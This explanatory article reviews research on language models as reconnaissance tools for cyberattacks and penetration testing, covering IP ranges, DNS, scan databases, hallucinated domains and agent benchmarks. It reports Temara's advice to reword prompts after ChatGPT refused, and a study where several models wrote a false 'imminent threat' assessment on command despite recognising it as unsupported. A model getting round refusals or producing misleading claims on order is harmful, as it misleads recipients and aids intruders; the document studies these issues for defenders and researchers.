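# Language models in reconnaissance for cyberattacks: what they gather about network targets, how accurate it is, and who benefits

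## What attackers want to know about a network, and how a language model can supply it

Reconnaissance means gathering information about a target before or during an intrusion. Someone who wants to break into a company's network first has to learn which machines the company runs, their internet addresses, and what software on them accepts outside connections. The company's security staff need the same information so they can fix weaknesses before anyone else finds them. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do part of this work for either side.

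The usual reference for attackers' methods is ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Its reconnaissance category covers any gathering of information that helps an attacker pick a target and plan the next move. *Survey and Taxonomy of Adversarial Reconnaissance Techniques* (Roy, Sharmin and colleagues, 2021) divides that information into two kinds. Non-technical information, such as staff names, office locations and suppliers, mostly helps attackers trick people, while technical information about networks, machines, applications and accounts helps them find system weaknesses.

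Reconnaissance continues after an intruder breaks into a network. Roy and colleagues call the work before the break-in external and the work after it internal. Internal reconnaissance can take a long time. The group that cut power in part of Ukraine in December 2015 had studied the network from within for six months. The thieves who took $81 million from Bangladesh Bank belonged to a group that sometimes spent two years inside a network before moving any money. External reconnaissance yields less detail, but defenders are also less likely to notice it.

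### Addresses, names and services

Every device on the internet needs a numerical identifier, its IP (Internet Protocol) address. In IPv4, the older and still common version, an address is 32 bits long, which allows 4,294,967,296 possible addresses. People write an address as four numbers separated by dots. Each number represents eight bits, so it ranges from 0 to 255.

Organisations usually receive addresses in blocks of consecutive numbers, called IP ranges, and a slash followed by a number gives the size of the block. *Understanding IP Addressing and CIDR Charts*, a guide from RIPE NCC, the registry that serves Europe and the Middle East, uses 192.0.2.0/24 as an example. The first 24 bits, written 192.0.2, are fixed, which leaves eight bits free and gives the block 2⁸, or 256, addresses, from 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.255. A smaller number after the slash means a bigger block, so a /26 holds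 64 addresses and a /16 holds 65,536. Writing /16 instead of /24 makes the range 256 times too large.

This block belongs to nobody. *IPv4 Address Blocks Reserved for Documentation* (Arkko, Cotton and Vegoda, 2010) lists it as one of three blocks that writers may use in examples without pointing to a real network.

An organisation's real IP address ranges show an attacker where to look. MITRE notes that they can also hint at the organisation's size, its location, its internet provider and where it hosts its public systems. A tester working for the organisation uses the same ranges to tell which machines are in scope and which belong to someone else.

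Domain names give network addresses a readable form. *ClaimMirage* (2026), a paper on how language models judge such names, reads help.example.com from right to left: "com" is the top-level domain, "example" is the registered label, and "help" is a subdomain. Whoever registers example.com can normally create as many subdomains as they like. The name of a subdomain, such as "mail" or "test", often gives a fair idea of what the machine behind it does. Attackers and security testers are interested in forgotten test machines for the same reason.

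The Domain Name System (DNS) connects names to addresses. Its records, which name servers hand out on request, give the addresses of an organisation's websites, mail servers and other hosts. According to MITRE, the records for mail and some free-text records can also reveal which outside cloud companies the organisation relies on. An attacker can use this information to choose suppliers to impersonate or attack, and a tester can use it to see which systems belong to somebody else.

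Registration records cover who registered a domain, through which company, and which name servers serve it. For decades people looked these up through a service called WHOIS. *Launching RDAP; Sunsetting WHOIS* (2025), from ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, announced that a successor, the Registration Data Access Protocol, would be the definitive source for domains with generic endings such as .com from 28 January 2025. Under ICANN's technical guide, registrars now withhold the owner's details in most cases, according to Mondaq's *From WhoIs to RDAP*, though the details still sometimes appear. People with a legitimate interest, including police and security professionals, can ask for the withheld details. A language model's training text contains many older descriptions of WHOIS as an open phone book, which are now out of date.

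The last kind of information, ports and services, matters most to somebody looking for a way in. A service is a program that answers requests from other machines, such as a web or mail server. A port is one of about 65,000 numbered channels on which a machine can offer a service. By convention web servers use port 80, so a scanner that finds port 80 open may well report a web server there. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), from the American standards institute NIST, warns that such a report needs further checking. The convention is also weak. *Censys* (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025), which describes one company's continuous survey of the internet, cites research that found that under 3% of the services using the web's basic protocol were on port 80.

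Many services also send a banner, a short greeting that may include the product's name and version. Attackers and testers compare the version with public lists of known flaws. But an administrator can change the banner, and even an unaltered one can be misleading, because some suppliers fix flaws in old software without changing its version number, so a patched machine still looks vulnerable.

### Passive and active reconnaissance

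Passive reconnaissance consults public records and never touches the target's systems. Active reconnaissance sends traffic to them. (NIST's guide uses "passive" in another sense, for listening to traffic from inside a network.)

The difference between passive and active reconnaissance matters most for detection. Registration records and old scan results are held in databases that other people run. MITRE's *Search Open Technical Databases* (2020) says that the target may not see an intruder reading them and that preventive controls cannot easily stop the practice. It advises limiting what outsiders can find. Active probing is easier to detect because, as NIST points out, probes can set off intrusion alarms and reveal where they came from. Some can also crash older systems. But probing shows the network as it is today, except for machines that are switched off or behind a firewall. NIST describes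 the results of discovery as "seldom completely accurate".

Public scan databases fall between the two. Companies such as Shodan and Censys probe the whole internet and let customers search the results, so a customer can look up a target without sending it anything. But the results can be out of date. Durumeric and colleagues looked up 10,000 random addresses in five such databases, then checked whether the listed services were still running. They estimate that 92% of the services Censys listed were still there, against 68% for Shodan and only 10% for ZoomEye, a Chinese competitor. Durumeric and colleagues all work for Censys, so its first place should be treated with some caution. The wide spread among its rivals is harder to attribute to bias, since the databases with the oldest entries were also the least accurate.

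A penetration test uses all of these methods with the owner's permission. NIST divides a test into four phases: planning, discovery, attack and reporting. In planning, managers approve the test, and the testers and client agree on rules. Discovery is the reconnaissance phase. The testers may start with only a list of addresses, search public sources as an outsider would, and then scan. NIST tells them to verify that the addresses belong to the client before they begin.

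Security testers and intruders use almost the same techniques, but testers have permission. A question about a company's mail servers reads the same with or without that permission, so it is hard for AI companies to decide whom to help.

### Three ways a model can answer

When asked which addresses, domains and services an organisation has, a language model can answer from what it retains of its training text, from documents or search results supplied to it, or by running tools itself. These three kinds of answer may look identical, but they go wrong in different ways.

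A language model can answer questions about a network from memory, using what it retained from training. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts text well, but does not build a directory of networks for it to consult. The model may retain facts about a large, much-discussed organisation because they appeared in many documents. The training text may have contained almost nothing about a small water company, but the model can still produce a fluent hallucination, a false statement presented as fact. ChatGPT mostly worked from memory in 2023, when it answered questions about target networks for a study.

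*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) measures how readily models invent facts about things that do not exist. It tested 23 models on more than 60,000 made-up terms and entities based on real ones. Average hallucination rates reached 86.7% in some cases. Even the most advanced models often answered when they should have declined, especially when the question assumed that the thing existed, as a question about an organisation's address ranges does. *PhantomBench* did not test IP addresses, however, so its figures show a tendency but do not give an error rate for reconnaissance.

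*Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) describes how models can write code that refers to unregistered domains, which an attacker could then register and fill with malicious code. In reconnaissance, an invented domain is less of a problem because one lookup usually exposes it. An invented address range is worse because any four numbers from 0 to 255 make a well-formed address, and the range may well belong to someone uninvolved.

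The information a language model learned in training also goes out of date. Training text is typically months old by the time anyone uses the model, and some of it was already old when the model was trained. By comparison, when Durumeric and colleagues put 100 decoy machines online, Censys found them after about 12 hours on average and Shodan after about 77 hours.

A model given a current registration record or a page of search results no longer has to invent facts, but it can read the text correctly and still misjudge which systems belong to the target company. For example, an address in the company's DNS records may belong to a hosting firm with thousands of other customers, and a certificate (the digital document used to verify a website's identity) may name a subsidiary that the company has since sold.

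The text can also mislead the model. *ClaimMirage* finds that claims made in a domain name can change a model's judgement of whether the name is a threat. The word "official" in a name is not evidence that the site is official, since whoever registered the name chose the word. The paper also cites earlier work in which text planted in log files altered a model's security analysis. If the supplied records are old, the answer will be out of date too, even though it appears to have been looked up.

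A language model can gather facts about a network by operating tools. A model that uses tools to choose and carry out a series of steps towards a goal is called an agent. It can query a database, read the result and decide what to look at next, and the facts it finds can be only minutes old. The agent adds judgement about the results. According to NIST's guide, written long before such agents existed, port scanners had not automated that part of the job.

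The results need that judgement because Shodan's labels can be badly wrong. Durumeric and colleagues found that of some 216,000 devices Shodan listed as using an industrial control protocol, only about 2,600 actually used it. Shodan had applied the label to machines that returned the words "operating" and "system", as hundreds of thousands of ordinary web servers do. In *Trust but Verify*, Huang, Griffioen and colleagues (2025) tested the labels that Shodan derives from banners to mark machines as vulnerable. They compared the labels for 20 known flaws with the results of their own harmless probes and found that more than 95% were false positives. Shodan tracks more than 8,000 flaws in this way, so 20 is a small sample, and Huang and colleagues do not call it representative. Their probes also missed about a fifth of the vulnerable machines in a controlled test, but an error of that size cannot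 account for so many false positives.

An agent that accepts such a label without checking it will report a vulnerable server where there is none, and any steps it then plans around that server will be based on the same mistake. Agents also answer from memory when a tool returns nothing useful, so a single report can present a fresh scan result, a bad inference and an invention with equal confidence.

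### Precision, recall and who can live with errors

Precision and recall describe how good a list of machines is. Precision is the share of machines on the list that should be there, and recall is the share of machines that should be on the list and are.

If an organisation exposes 40 machines to the internet and a model lists 50 addresses, 30 of which belong to those machines, the model's precision is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Its recall is 30 out of 40, or 75%. A single "accuracy" figure would not show both the 20 wrong entries and the 10 missing machines.

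Higher precision often comes with lower recall, and vice versa. Huang and colleagues ran a controlled test on machines they had set up themselves, so they knew which were vulnerable. Their own probes had a precision of 100% and a recall of 79%, meaning they raised no false alarms but missed four vulnerable machines. ONYPHE, a commercial scanning service, found every vulnerable machine, but its precision was 80%.

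An incomplete list of machines can be enough for an attacker but not for a defender, because an attacker needs only one way in and a defender has to cover them all. In the invented organisation, if four of the 40 machines have a serious weakness and the model omits ten machines at random, the chance that its list includes all four weak machines is 30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37, or about 30%. The chance that it includes none of them is 10/40 × 9/39 × 8/38 × 7/37, or about 0.2%. A list with 75% recall therefore gives an attacker at least one weak machine about 99.8% of the time, but omits at least one that the defender needs to protect about 70% of the time.

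Surveys are more likely to miss some machines than others, which probably makes things worse for the defender. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that Censys detects 98% of services on the ten most popular ports but 62% across all ports, and they remark that finding the first 80% of services takes only the first 20% of the effort. The machines that a survey misses tend to be unusual ones in unexpected places, and they may also be poorly maintained because people have overlooked them.

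Low precision hurts both attackers and defenders, though not equally. Durumeric and colleagues say that most of their users care more about accuracy than coverage, because every false alarm takes time away from real problems. A wrong address may waste only a few seconds of an attacker's time, but it may do much more harm if the probe reaches a monitored network. Some attackers also can't tolerate low recall. A criminal who will take any victim can discard a poor list and try another company, but a spy who wants one particular mail server gains nothing from a list of the other 39 machines.

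## The 2023 study that asked ChatGPT about target networks

In *Maximizing Penetration Testing Success with Effective Reconnaissance Techniques using ChatGPT* (2023), Sheetal Temara of the University of the Cumberlands in Kentucky tried ChatGPT as a reconnaissance tool less than four months after its public release. Temara wanted to help penetration testers, pointing out that they have limited time for each job while real attackers can generally take as long as they like, so a quicker way to gather background would be useful.

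Temara picked eight kinds of information that testers commonly collect and, after a lot of trial and error, wrote a reusable question for each. Three are the organisation's IP ranges, domain names and network protocols. Four concern its website: the ciphers (the methods that scramble the data), the versions of the encryption protocol, the products behind the site, and the partner sites it links to. The last is the technology the organisation uses more widely.

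Temara reports that ChatGPT returned something for all eight. The IP ranges came in slash notation, and the domain names included subdomains, international domains and those of subsidiaries. The abstract also lists network layout and open ports as information ChatGPT can supply, but the results include no question about either.

Temara concludes that ChatGPT is "a valuable tool" for reconnaissance and greatly improves efficiency by combining the abilities of several existing tools. In a revised version under the same title, Temara (2024) goes further, saying that ChatGPT "significantly benefits penetration testers".

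### What the study left unchecked

Temara does not name a target, compare ChatGPT's answers with registration records or scans, or report an error rate, precision or recall. Readers therefore cannot tell whether any address range in the study was right, and they cannot check because Temara states that the study generated no dataset. The claim about efficiency is also unsupported, because Temara does not report timings of ChatGPT against the tools it was supposed to replace.

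Temara also wrongly describes the number after the slash in an IP range as the number of addresses the range contains. A /24 range contains 256 addresses, so a tester who made the same mistake would get the scope of a test badly wrong.

Checking was possible at the time. In the same month, a networking blogger asked ChatGPT about an incident in internet routing, the system by which networks exchange information about where to send traffic. *ChatGPT on BGP Routing Security* (2023) recounts that the answer described an experiment a named researcher had supposedly run on 6 June 2019. The blogger asked the researcher, who said that none of it was true. There was a routing incident that day, but it happened because a Swiss data-centre company leaked 70,000 routes to a Chinese network. Nothing in ChatGPT's wording indicated that the story was invented. OpenAI now warns users that ChatGPT can sound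 confident when it is wrong, and tells them to verify important information.

Temara's paper does support the narrower finding that in early 2023 ChatGPT would often answer questions about a named organisation's network, in the format a tester expects. This matters for the debate about what AI companies should allow, but it is not evidence that the answers were any good.

### Answers that fit almost any company

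Many of the answers that Temara lists would be true of nearly every large organisation. The network protocols include IPv4 and those for web pages, email, domain lookups and clock synchronisation. The suppliers include Microsoft, Google, Cisco, Oracle and Amazon's cloud service. The encryption versions run from SSL 3.0, which is long obsolete, to TLS 1.3, which is current, so a tester cannot learn from the list whether the site still accepts an old, weak version, which was the reason for asking.

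Answers like these can score well and still be useless. Suppose 90 of 100 large companies use a certain product, and a model names it for all 100. The model is right 90% of the time and misses no company that uses the product, but it is wrong about all ten that don't. Its answers don't distinguish between the two groups, and anyone could have made the same guess without the model.

The study needed a control, and a simple one would have been to ask the same questions about an invented company. If ChatGPT also listed Cisco equipment and Microsoft software for the invented company, those answers would not be evidence about the real one. The two companies would have to be similar in size and industry, because a model can infer a lot from a name with "bank" in it. An answer that differed between the two companies would still need checking, since it could be specific to the real company and wrong.

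General benchmarks show that models often fail a control of this kind. *HalluLens* (2025) asked 13 models about 1,950 invented businesses, events and product brands, after web searches had found no trace of the names. The models treated them as real in 2% to 78% of cases, and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released a year after Temara's study, did so in 19%. The businesses included restaurants and bookshops, and the questions asked for a general description, so the rates for questions about a company's network could be quite different.

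### Refusals and answers that changed

Temara acknowledges that ChatGPT rejected some requests outright, and that questions that had once produced usable information often produced invalid answers later. Temara attributes this to ChatGPT's continual training and advises testers to be flexible and determined in how they word their questions.

Some of the variation probably arises simply because a chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. OpenAI also replaces its models and changes its rules from time to time. But an organisation's registered address ranges do not depend on who is asking or how. If ChatGPT listed different ranges a few days apart, at least one list was probably wrong or incomplete, and Temara does not explain how to tell which. An answer seems to have counted as "usable" if it had the right form.

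Rewording a question until it gets an answer makes this worse. Jung and Gonen's benchmark tested Gemini 3.6 Flash, a 2026 model from Google, on made-up names of events, creative works and places. The model failed to decline 9% of the time when asked whether such a thing existed, but 31% of the time when asked what the name referred to. Temara does not say whether ChatGPT refused for safety reasons or because it lacked the information. If it lacked the information, a tester who kept rewording the question may only have led it to replace a correct refusal with a made-up answer.

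Jung and Gonen read 64 replies in which models declined to answer and found that 17% still included a false claim about a related topic.

### Why recalled addresses are out of date or made up

A wrong address from a model may be out of date or may never have been correct. *HalluLens* counts only the second kind as hallucination, because an out-of-date answer still matches the training text. The distinction matters less to a tester, who gets a wrong address either way.

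The addresses a model gives can be out of date because networks change and old text stays online. Suppose a company lists its IP range on a support page in 2019, then moves its website to a cloud provider in 2022 and sells the range. A model trained on the old page but not on any record of the sale may still give that range, which now belongs to somebody else. ChatGPT was especially prone to this in March 2023 because its training text largely ended in 2021 and it could not yet search the web.

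Made-up addresses come from the way language models produce text. Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, tested ChatGPT's links to ten publications, mostly by asking about their exclusive investigations. ChatGPT often seemed to predict the most likely web address for a story instead of giving the correct one. *Per-Entity Bias Mapping for AI Visibility* (2026) found a similar pattern in web addresses that models had fabricated. About half had a real domain and an invented page, while nearly a third did not connect. The paper suggests checking a web archive to tell old addresses from invented ones, since it may hold a copy of a page that once existed.

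A model can guess domains much more accurately than IP ranges. Many companies use their own name followed by .com, so a model that has retained nothing about a company can still often guess its domain correctly. A company's name gives no clue to its IP addresses, though. IPv4 has 16,777,216 blocks of 256 addresses, and a model that has not retained the right block has almost no chance of guessing it. The error rates measured for domains therefore probably understate how often a model gets IP ranges wrong.

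### How often models name the wrong domain

*ClaimMirage*, the paper on misleading domain names, includes the most direct test of recall. In September 2026 its researchers asked five open-weight models, which anyone can download, for the official domains of 64 brands, mostly technology and software firms. They gave no hints and asked each question twice. The models named between 54 and 61 domains correctly, or 84% to 95%, and gave the same answers both times. The smallest model declined to answer for ten brands and got the other 54 right, while the others sometimes named a wrong domain.

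These scores are good, but 55 of the 64 official domains end in .com. If most of those consist of the brand's name followed by .com, adding .com to every name would have got nearly as many right as the models did. The brands are also well known and the models were fairly small, so the results may not apply to a regional water company or to the strongest models of late 2026.

A much-repeated 2025 figure, from Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, looks far worse. The internet security company asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models where to log in to 50 brands, using the plain language a customer might use. Over several rounds, the models gave 97 different domains. The right brand owned 64 of them, 28 were unregistered or inactive, and five belonged to unrelated businesses. Netcraft concludes that more than one in three users could be sent to a site the brand does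 not own.

That conclusion does not follow, because Netcraft counted distinct domains, not answers. If a model answers the same question 100 times, giving the correct domain 95 times and a different wrong one each of the other five times, only 5% of its answers are wrong, but five of the six domains it named (83%) are wrong. The error rate per answer could therefore be much lower than Netcraft's 34%. Netcraft is also inconsistent about what the 34% refers to. Its article opens by applying the figure to 131 hostnames (full names, subdomains included), but its breakdown calculates it from the 97 domains those hostnames belong to. ThaiCERT's *Experts Warn of New Phishing Threats Using LLMs* (2025) repeated the hostname version.

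Netcraft also reports that credit unions and regional banks fared worse than global brands, though it gives no numbers. This is plausible, because models seem to respond to questions about obscure organisations much as they do to questions about organisations that don't exist. Jung and Gonen compared how often models declined to answer about invented names and about real ones. The rates for invented names correlated strongly with those for rare real names (0.78) but only weakly with those for common ones (0.31).

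The largest study is *Phantom Squatting* (2026), by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It covered 913 brands and collected 2.1 million different web addresses from two small, cheap models released in 2025. About 37% of the addresses did not exist (45% for one model and 28% for the other). The rate rose when the researchers set the models to choose words more randomly.

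These rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see, because Unit 42 was looking for errors. The researchers designed their questions to exploit known weaknesses in the models. They discarded every reply in which a model gave no address or said it did not know, and like Netcraft they counted each address once, no matter how often it appeared. Palo Alto Networks also sells protection against the threat the study describes.

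Most of the non-existent addresses were invented pages or subdomains of real domains. Unit 42 says that 10.8% of them, about 87,600, used a main domain that nobody had registered, which would be about 4% of all the addresses collected. But it also says that the models invented about 250,000 different unregistered domains, and 87,600 addresses cannot contain that many. If the larger number is correct, at least 11% of all the addresses collected used an unregistered domain.

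An answer can be wrong even if a model repeats it or several models agree on it. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) collected almost 200,000 coding answers from five leading models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and checked the software packages they recommended against the official registries. All five models had invented the same 104 package names. The models had presumably learned the same naming patterns, so their agreement showed only that the names were plausible.

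Models also invent domains, and criminals sometimes choose the same names. On 8 March 2026, both of Unit 42's models invented the same domain for a national postal service's online marketplace. On 31 March, a criminal registered it and put up a copy of the marketplace to steal payment details. A lookup would have exposed the mistake before 31 March, but afterwards the domain worked, so a tester would have had to find out who owned it.

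Access to web search does not remove the problem, at least for links. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) checked the web addresses that ten models cited and classed between 3% and 13% of them as invented, depending on the model. The models with the lowest and highest rates could both search the web.

### No error rate for IP ranges

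None of these studies tested IP ranges, and there appears to be no published measurement of how often a model correctly recalls a named organisation's ranges. Temara's first and most specific claim, that ChatGPT returns a target's address ranges, has less evidence for or against it than Temara's other claims.

The closest work on invented addresses is *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), though it tested a different task. The researchers had models write rules for intrusion detection systems, which watch network traffic for signs of attack. They counted a rule as hallucinated if it contained IP addresses absent from the material they supplied or referred to an unrelated software flaw. At first, hardly any model hallucinated more than 10% of its rules, but the share rose quickly once the researchers added sample attack code to the material. Most of the hallucinations were IP addresses. The researchers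 attribute this to the models having seen many more addresses than flaw numbers, because published rules are full of addresses.

*IPGeoAI* (2026) gave a model the names and countries of network operators and asked it to describe each operator's type of network. The descriptions agreed with a public registry 76% of the time. *IPGeoAI* takes this as confirmation that the model was supplying real knowledge and not hallucinations, which seems generous when about a quarter of the descriptions disagreed. The 76% is also hard to judge without knowing how often the most common description would have matched if it had been given for every network.

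Matching address ranges to owners is difficult even with the records at hand. *Airavat* (2026), a system in which language models design and write internet measurement programs, attempted this using registry and routing data instead of memory. Routing data can include a default route, 0.0.0.0/0, which covers every IPv4 address and is used for traffic that matches no other route. None of the programs the system produced removed this route, so they all assigned every range to a catch-all entry instead of to its owner.

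## Tests on a fictional organisation and on practice networks

Temara's 2023 study could not show whether ChatGPT's answers about target networks were right. Later researchers invented the organisation or built the network themselves, so they knew the correct answers. They tested models that work from supplied documents and models that run tools, whereas ChatGPT in 2023 mostly answered from its training data.

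### Eight models and an invented group

*Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs in OSINT Investigations* (2026), by Baloyi, Siphambili and colleagues at South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), tested eight models on an invented group called the CtrlZ Society. OSINT, or open-source intelligence, is information assembled from publicly available sources. The researchers gave the models a file of the group's supposed online traces: social media posts, a Reddit thread, a Telegram message, a blog post, a news article, a code repository, a document on a text-sharing site and the registration record of its domain. No model could have read about the group in training, so anything true in an answer had to come from the file.

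The researchers told the models to separate facts from inferences, admit uncertainty and link every claim to a source. They then gave the models eight more prompts and rated each model on eight dimensions. They used high, medium or low for some dimensions, such as how well a model reconstructed the timeline or traced its claims to evidence. They used yes, no or partially for whether the model fell into a particular trap.

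Many of the models inferred from the domain's registration record that the group might be in Iceland, because Baloyi and colleagues describe the registrar as based there. The models had read the record correctly, but registrars sell domains to customers all over the world, so a registrar's location is very weak evidence of a customer's location. Somebody who relied on the inference could waste time on Icelandic networks and overlook the right ones. Baloyi and colleagues don't give the group a true location, so the inference was unsupported but not strictly false.

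When the researchers asked about possible mistakes, all the models generated answers stating that the Iceland inference might be wrong. Baloyi and colleagues do not report whether the models would have answered the same way about a claim that the file supported. If they would have, these answers do not help a user tell good claims from bad ones.

Other prompts tested how the models handled claims that the file did not support. When asked whether the group had links to foreign intelligence services or state-sponsored hackers, all eight models replied that there was no evidence of any. The researchers also told the models that several analysts saw the group as an emerging extremist organisation, and asked them to confirm this. According to the paper's text, all eight disagreed, but the results table marks Mistral's model only as "partially".

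The models did worse when the researchers told them to write a short intelligence summary asserting that the group was a credible and imminent threat. Meta's model described "a credible and increasingly imminent threat" to government and company systems, although the earlier analyses had indicated no threat. The paper is inconsistent about how many models complied. According to the text, most refused and four complied (Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Gemini), but the table also includes Grok, which would make it five of the eight.

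The models that complied had already shown that they could recognise an unsupported claim when asked directly. They wrote the false assessment because the user ordered it. That user knows where the assessment came from, but a colleague who receives it without the prompt does not. Something similar could happen in reconnaissance if a tester tells a model to list a network's weaknesses instead of asking whether the network has any.

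The ratings hardly reflect this failure. Meta's model received "high" for its overall investigation and for awareness of its own errors, despite writing the false assessment. Claude 3 also received "high" overall, although Baloyi and colleagues note that it added claims that could be inaccurate. The paper doesn't count wrong claims, so an answer rated "medium" could contain few or many. Several researchers rated the answers independently, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed, or whether the models gave the same answers when asked again.

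Claude 3 and Qwen 2.5, which date from 2024, were also old by 2026, and the paper identifies most of the other models only by brand. The file had no address ranges or scan results, and the single registration record was almost the only network data in it. The study is evidence that models read too much into such a record, but it cannot show how well they would map a network.

### A perfect score for reconnaissance

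Penetration-testing researchers do give models network data to work with, usually on practice machines that someone has deliberately built with known flaws. Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025), in *From Capabilities to Performance*, tested six systems on 14 of these machines, with 204 subtasks in all. (This is a different team from the one that checked Shodan's labels.) Three of the systems were general-purpose models, and the other three were built specially for penetration testing. The general-purpose models scored as follows:

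| Model | Reconnaissance subtasks completed | Average over seven stages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63% | 35.9% |

The averages cover the whole attack, from reconnaissance to taking control of further machines, and give each stage equal weight. Every system failed at one stage, intercepting traffic between two machines, which lowered all the averages. For the three specialised systems, the overall figures in the paper do not match its scores for the stages. One system averages 46% over the seven stages, but the paper gives its overall score as 26%.

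The perfect scores for reconnaissance show only that the systems identified the open ports that led to a way in. A system could also have reported services that did not exist and still scored 100%, so the score is closer to recall than to precision. An ordinary port scanner can find open ports without a language model. The model had to propose a suitable scan and identify which results mattered.

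People also helped. GPT-4's reconnaissance involved 24 interactions with a user and four human interventions, and Claude's involved 23 and seven.

The paper does not give the number of reconnaissance subtasks among the 204, but there may have been very few. Gemini's 63% is consistent with five successes out of eight, and one specialised system's 75% is consistent with six out of eight. With only eight subtasks, a model that had an 80% chance of succeeding at each one would get a perfect score in about one test out of six (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17).

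Some of the answers may also have been in GPT-4's and Claude's training data. The practice machines come from public collections, and enthusiasts often publish step-by-step solutions to such exercises, but a company's private network has no published solution. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe, 2025), a review of the field, describes a 2024 experiment in which models could solve practice challenges if similar ones were well documented in blog posts and walkthroughs.

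Huang, Dave and colleagues also analysed failures across the whole attack, not just in reconnaissance. Models invented commands or got the syntax wrong, sometimes repeatedly, even after an error message had shown the problem. Some systems lost track of what they had done and repeated scans, or did not use their reconnaissance findings in the next stage. Models also misread tool output, missed information buried in long text and had gaps in their knowledge. The researchers attribute 30% of this last group of failures to the models' tendency to always give an answer.

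A forgotten scan result matters more on a real network than on a practice machine, because repeating the scan gives defenders another chance to notice it.

### Where the models of 2026 stand

In *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) set agents a harder reconnaissance task. They built 70 practice targets, each with a known flaw in a web application or service, and asked the agents to name the flaw by its number in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Without extra help, two agent systems, each tested with GPT-5 and with Gemini 3 Pro, named the right flaw for 46% to 61% of the targets. In a second comparison, on 50 of the targets, five systems using Gemini 3 Pro scored 48% to 58%.

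These scores are lower than GPT-4's 100% because the newer models had a harder task. They had to work out what was wrong with the program behind an open port, while GPT-4 only had to find the port.

*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) divides a penetration test into six stages, beginning with information collection. The researchers gave that stage to a fixed set of conventional tools and tested nine language models only on the other five, on the grounds that those need expert analysis. A reconnaissance score therefore depends heavily on where researchers decide reconnaissance ends.

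According to Yu and colleagues, agents missed flaws mainly because they failed to pick out the relevant details from long, messy scan results. When an agent named the wrong flaw or none, the researchers told it the right one and let it continue. In 51 cases the agent then exploited a flaw it had been unable to find, so its obstacle had been reconnaissance.

In their headline comparison, Yu and colleagues contrast a success rate of up to 90% for exploiting flaws with about 50% for finding them. This exaggerates the difference between the two skills, because the agents had extra reference material only in the runs that produced the 90%. Without that material, the agents tested on all 70 targets exploited between 44% and 61% of the flaws, almost the same as the share they found.

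*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems with less guidance, giving them the addresses of 15 real web applications containing 110 flaws and letting them explore. The best system, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found and exploited an average of 16% of the flaws per run. Liu and colleagues don't score reconnaissance separately, but they conclude that the systems failed mainly because they explored too little of the attack surface, meaning everything an outsider could try to attack.

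The agents tended to stay on the obvious pages. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. Telling the agents which pages contained flaws raised success rates by up to 21.8 percentage points, which supports the researchers' explanation.

The results also varied a lot between runs. GPT-5.5 found 31 different flaws over three attempts, and 17 of them turned up at least twice. Given the 16% average, only five flaws can have turned up in all three runs. A single run would therefore miss many flaws that the agent could find.

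Liu and colleagues also tested internal reconnaissance, on eight simulated company networks. Of the networks' 156 machines, 113 were not part of any intended attack route, and the agents wasted many steps on these. In one case, agents took over an internal wiki but did not search it systematically for the information they needed to get further. Experienced penetration testers would normally look there.

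The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published stronger results on a smaller network. Its test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company with about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

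*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the 32 steps form nine milestones. AISI's chart, as described in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, labels the first milestone "initial reconnaissance". In their successful attempts, both models must have learned enough about the network to complete the attack. But completing it does not show how accurate the reconnaissance was, because a model can follow several false leads and still finish.

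GPT-5.5 did less well on the networks built by Liu and colleagues, completing an average of 32% of the tasks. The two tests differ in many ways, including how long the models could keep working. Liu and colleagues stopped each attempt after 500 steps or two hours. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and thinks that a larger allowance would probably have improved the results further. The limits may therefore have caused some of the failures in Liu and colleagues' tests, rather than a lack of ability.

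In July 2026, AISI estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best models anyone can download performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. This matters for reconnaissance because a company cannot monitor or ban people who run its model on their own computers.

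### Why a practice score is not an error rate for a real network

All of these practice tests gave the agent a starting point: a machine's address, a web application's address or a foothold inside the network. An outsider investigating a real organisation first has to work out which addresses and domains belong to it, and none of the tests measured that. An agent that scored 100% on a practice network could therefore still list machines that don't belong to the company it was asked about.

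Practice networks also come with a list of the weaknesses to be found, which real networks lack. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) show how much this matters in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. With permission, they had ten professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a large university's live network of about 8,000 machines. The professionals found 49 weaknesses between them, but no individual found more than 13, and most were each found by only one or two people.

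When testers' findings overlap so little, there are probably many more weaknesses that nobody has found. All ten professionals missed one on an old server because modern browsers would not open the server's web page, but both versions of the researchers' own agent found it. The true total is unknown, so nobody can calculate what share of it an agent found. Even a practice network's list of flaws can be incomplete. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested found genuine flaws that were not among the 110 listed, including some that were previously unknown.

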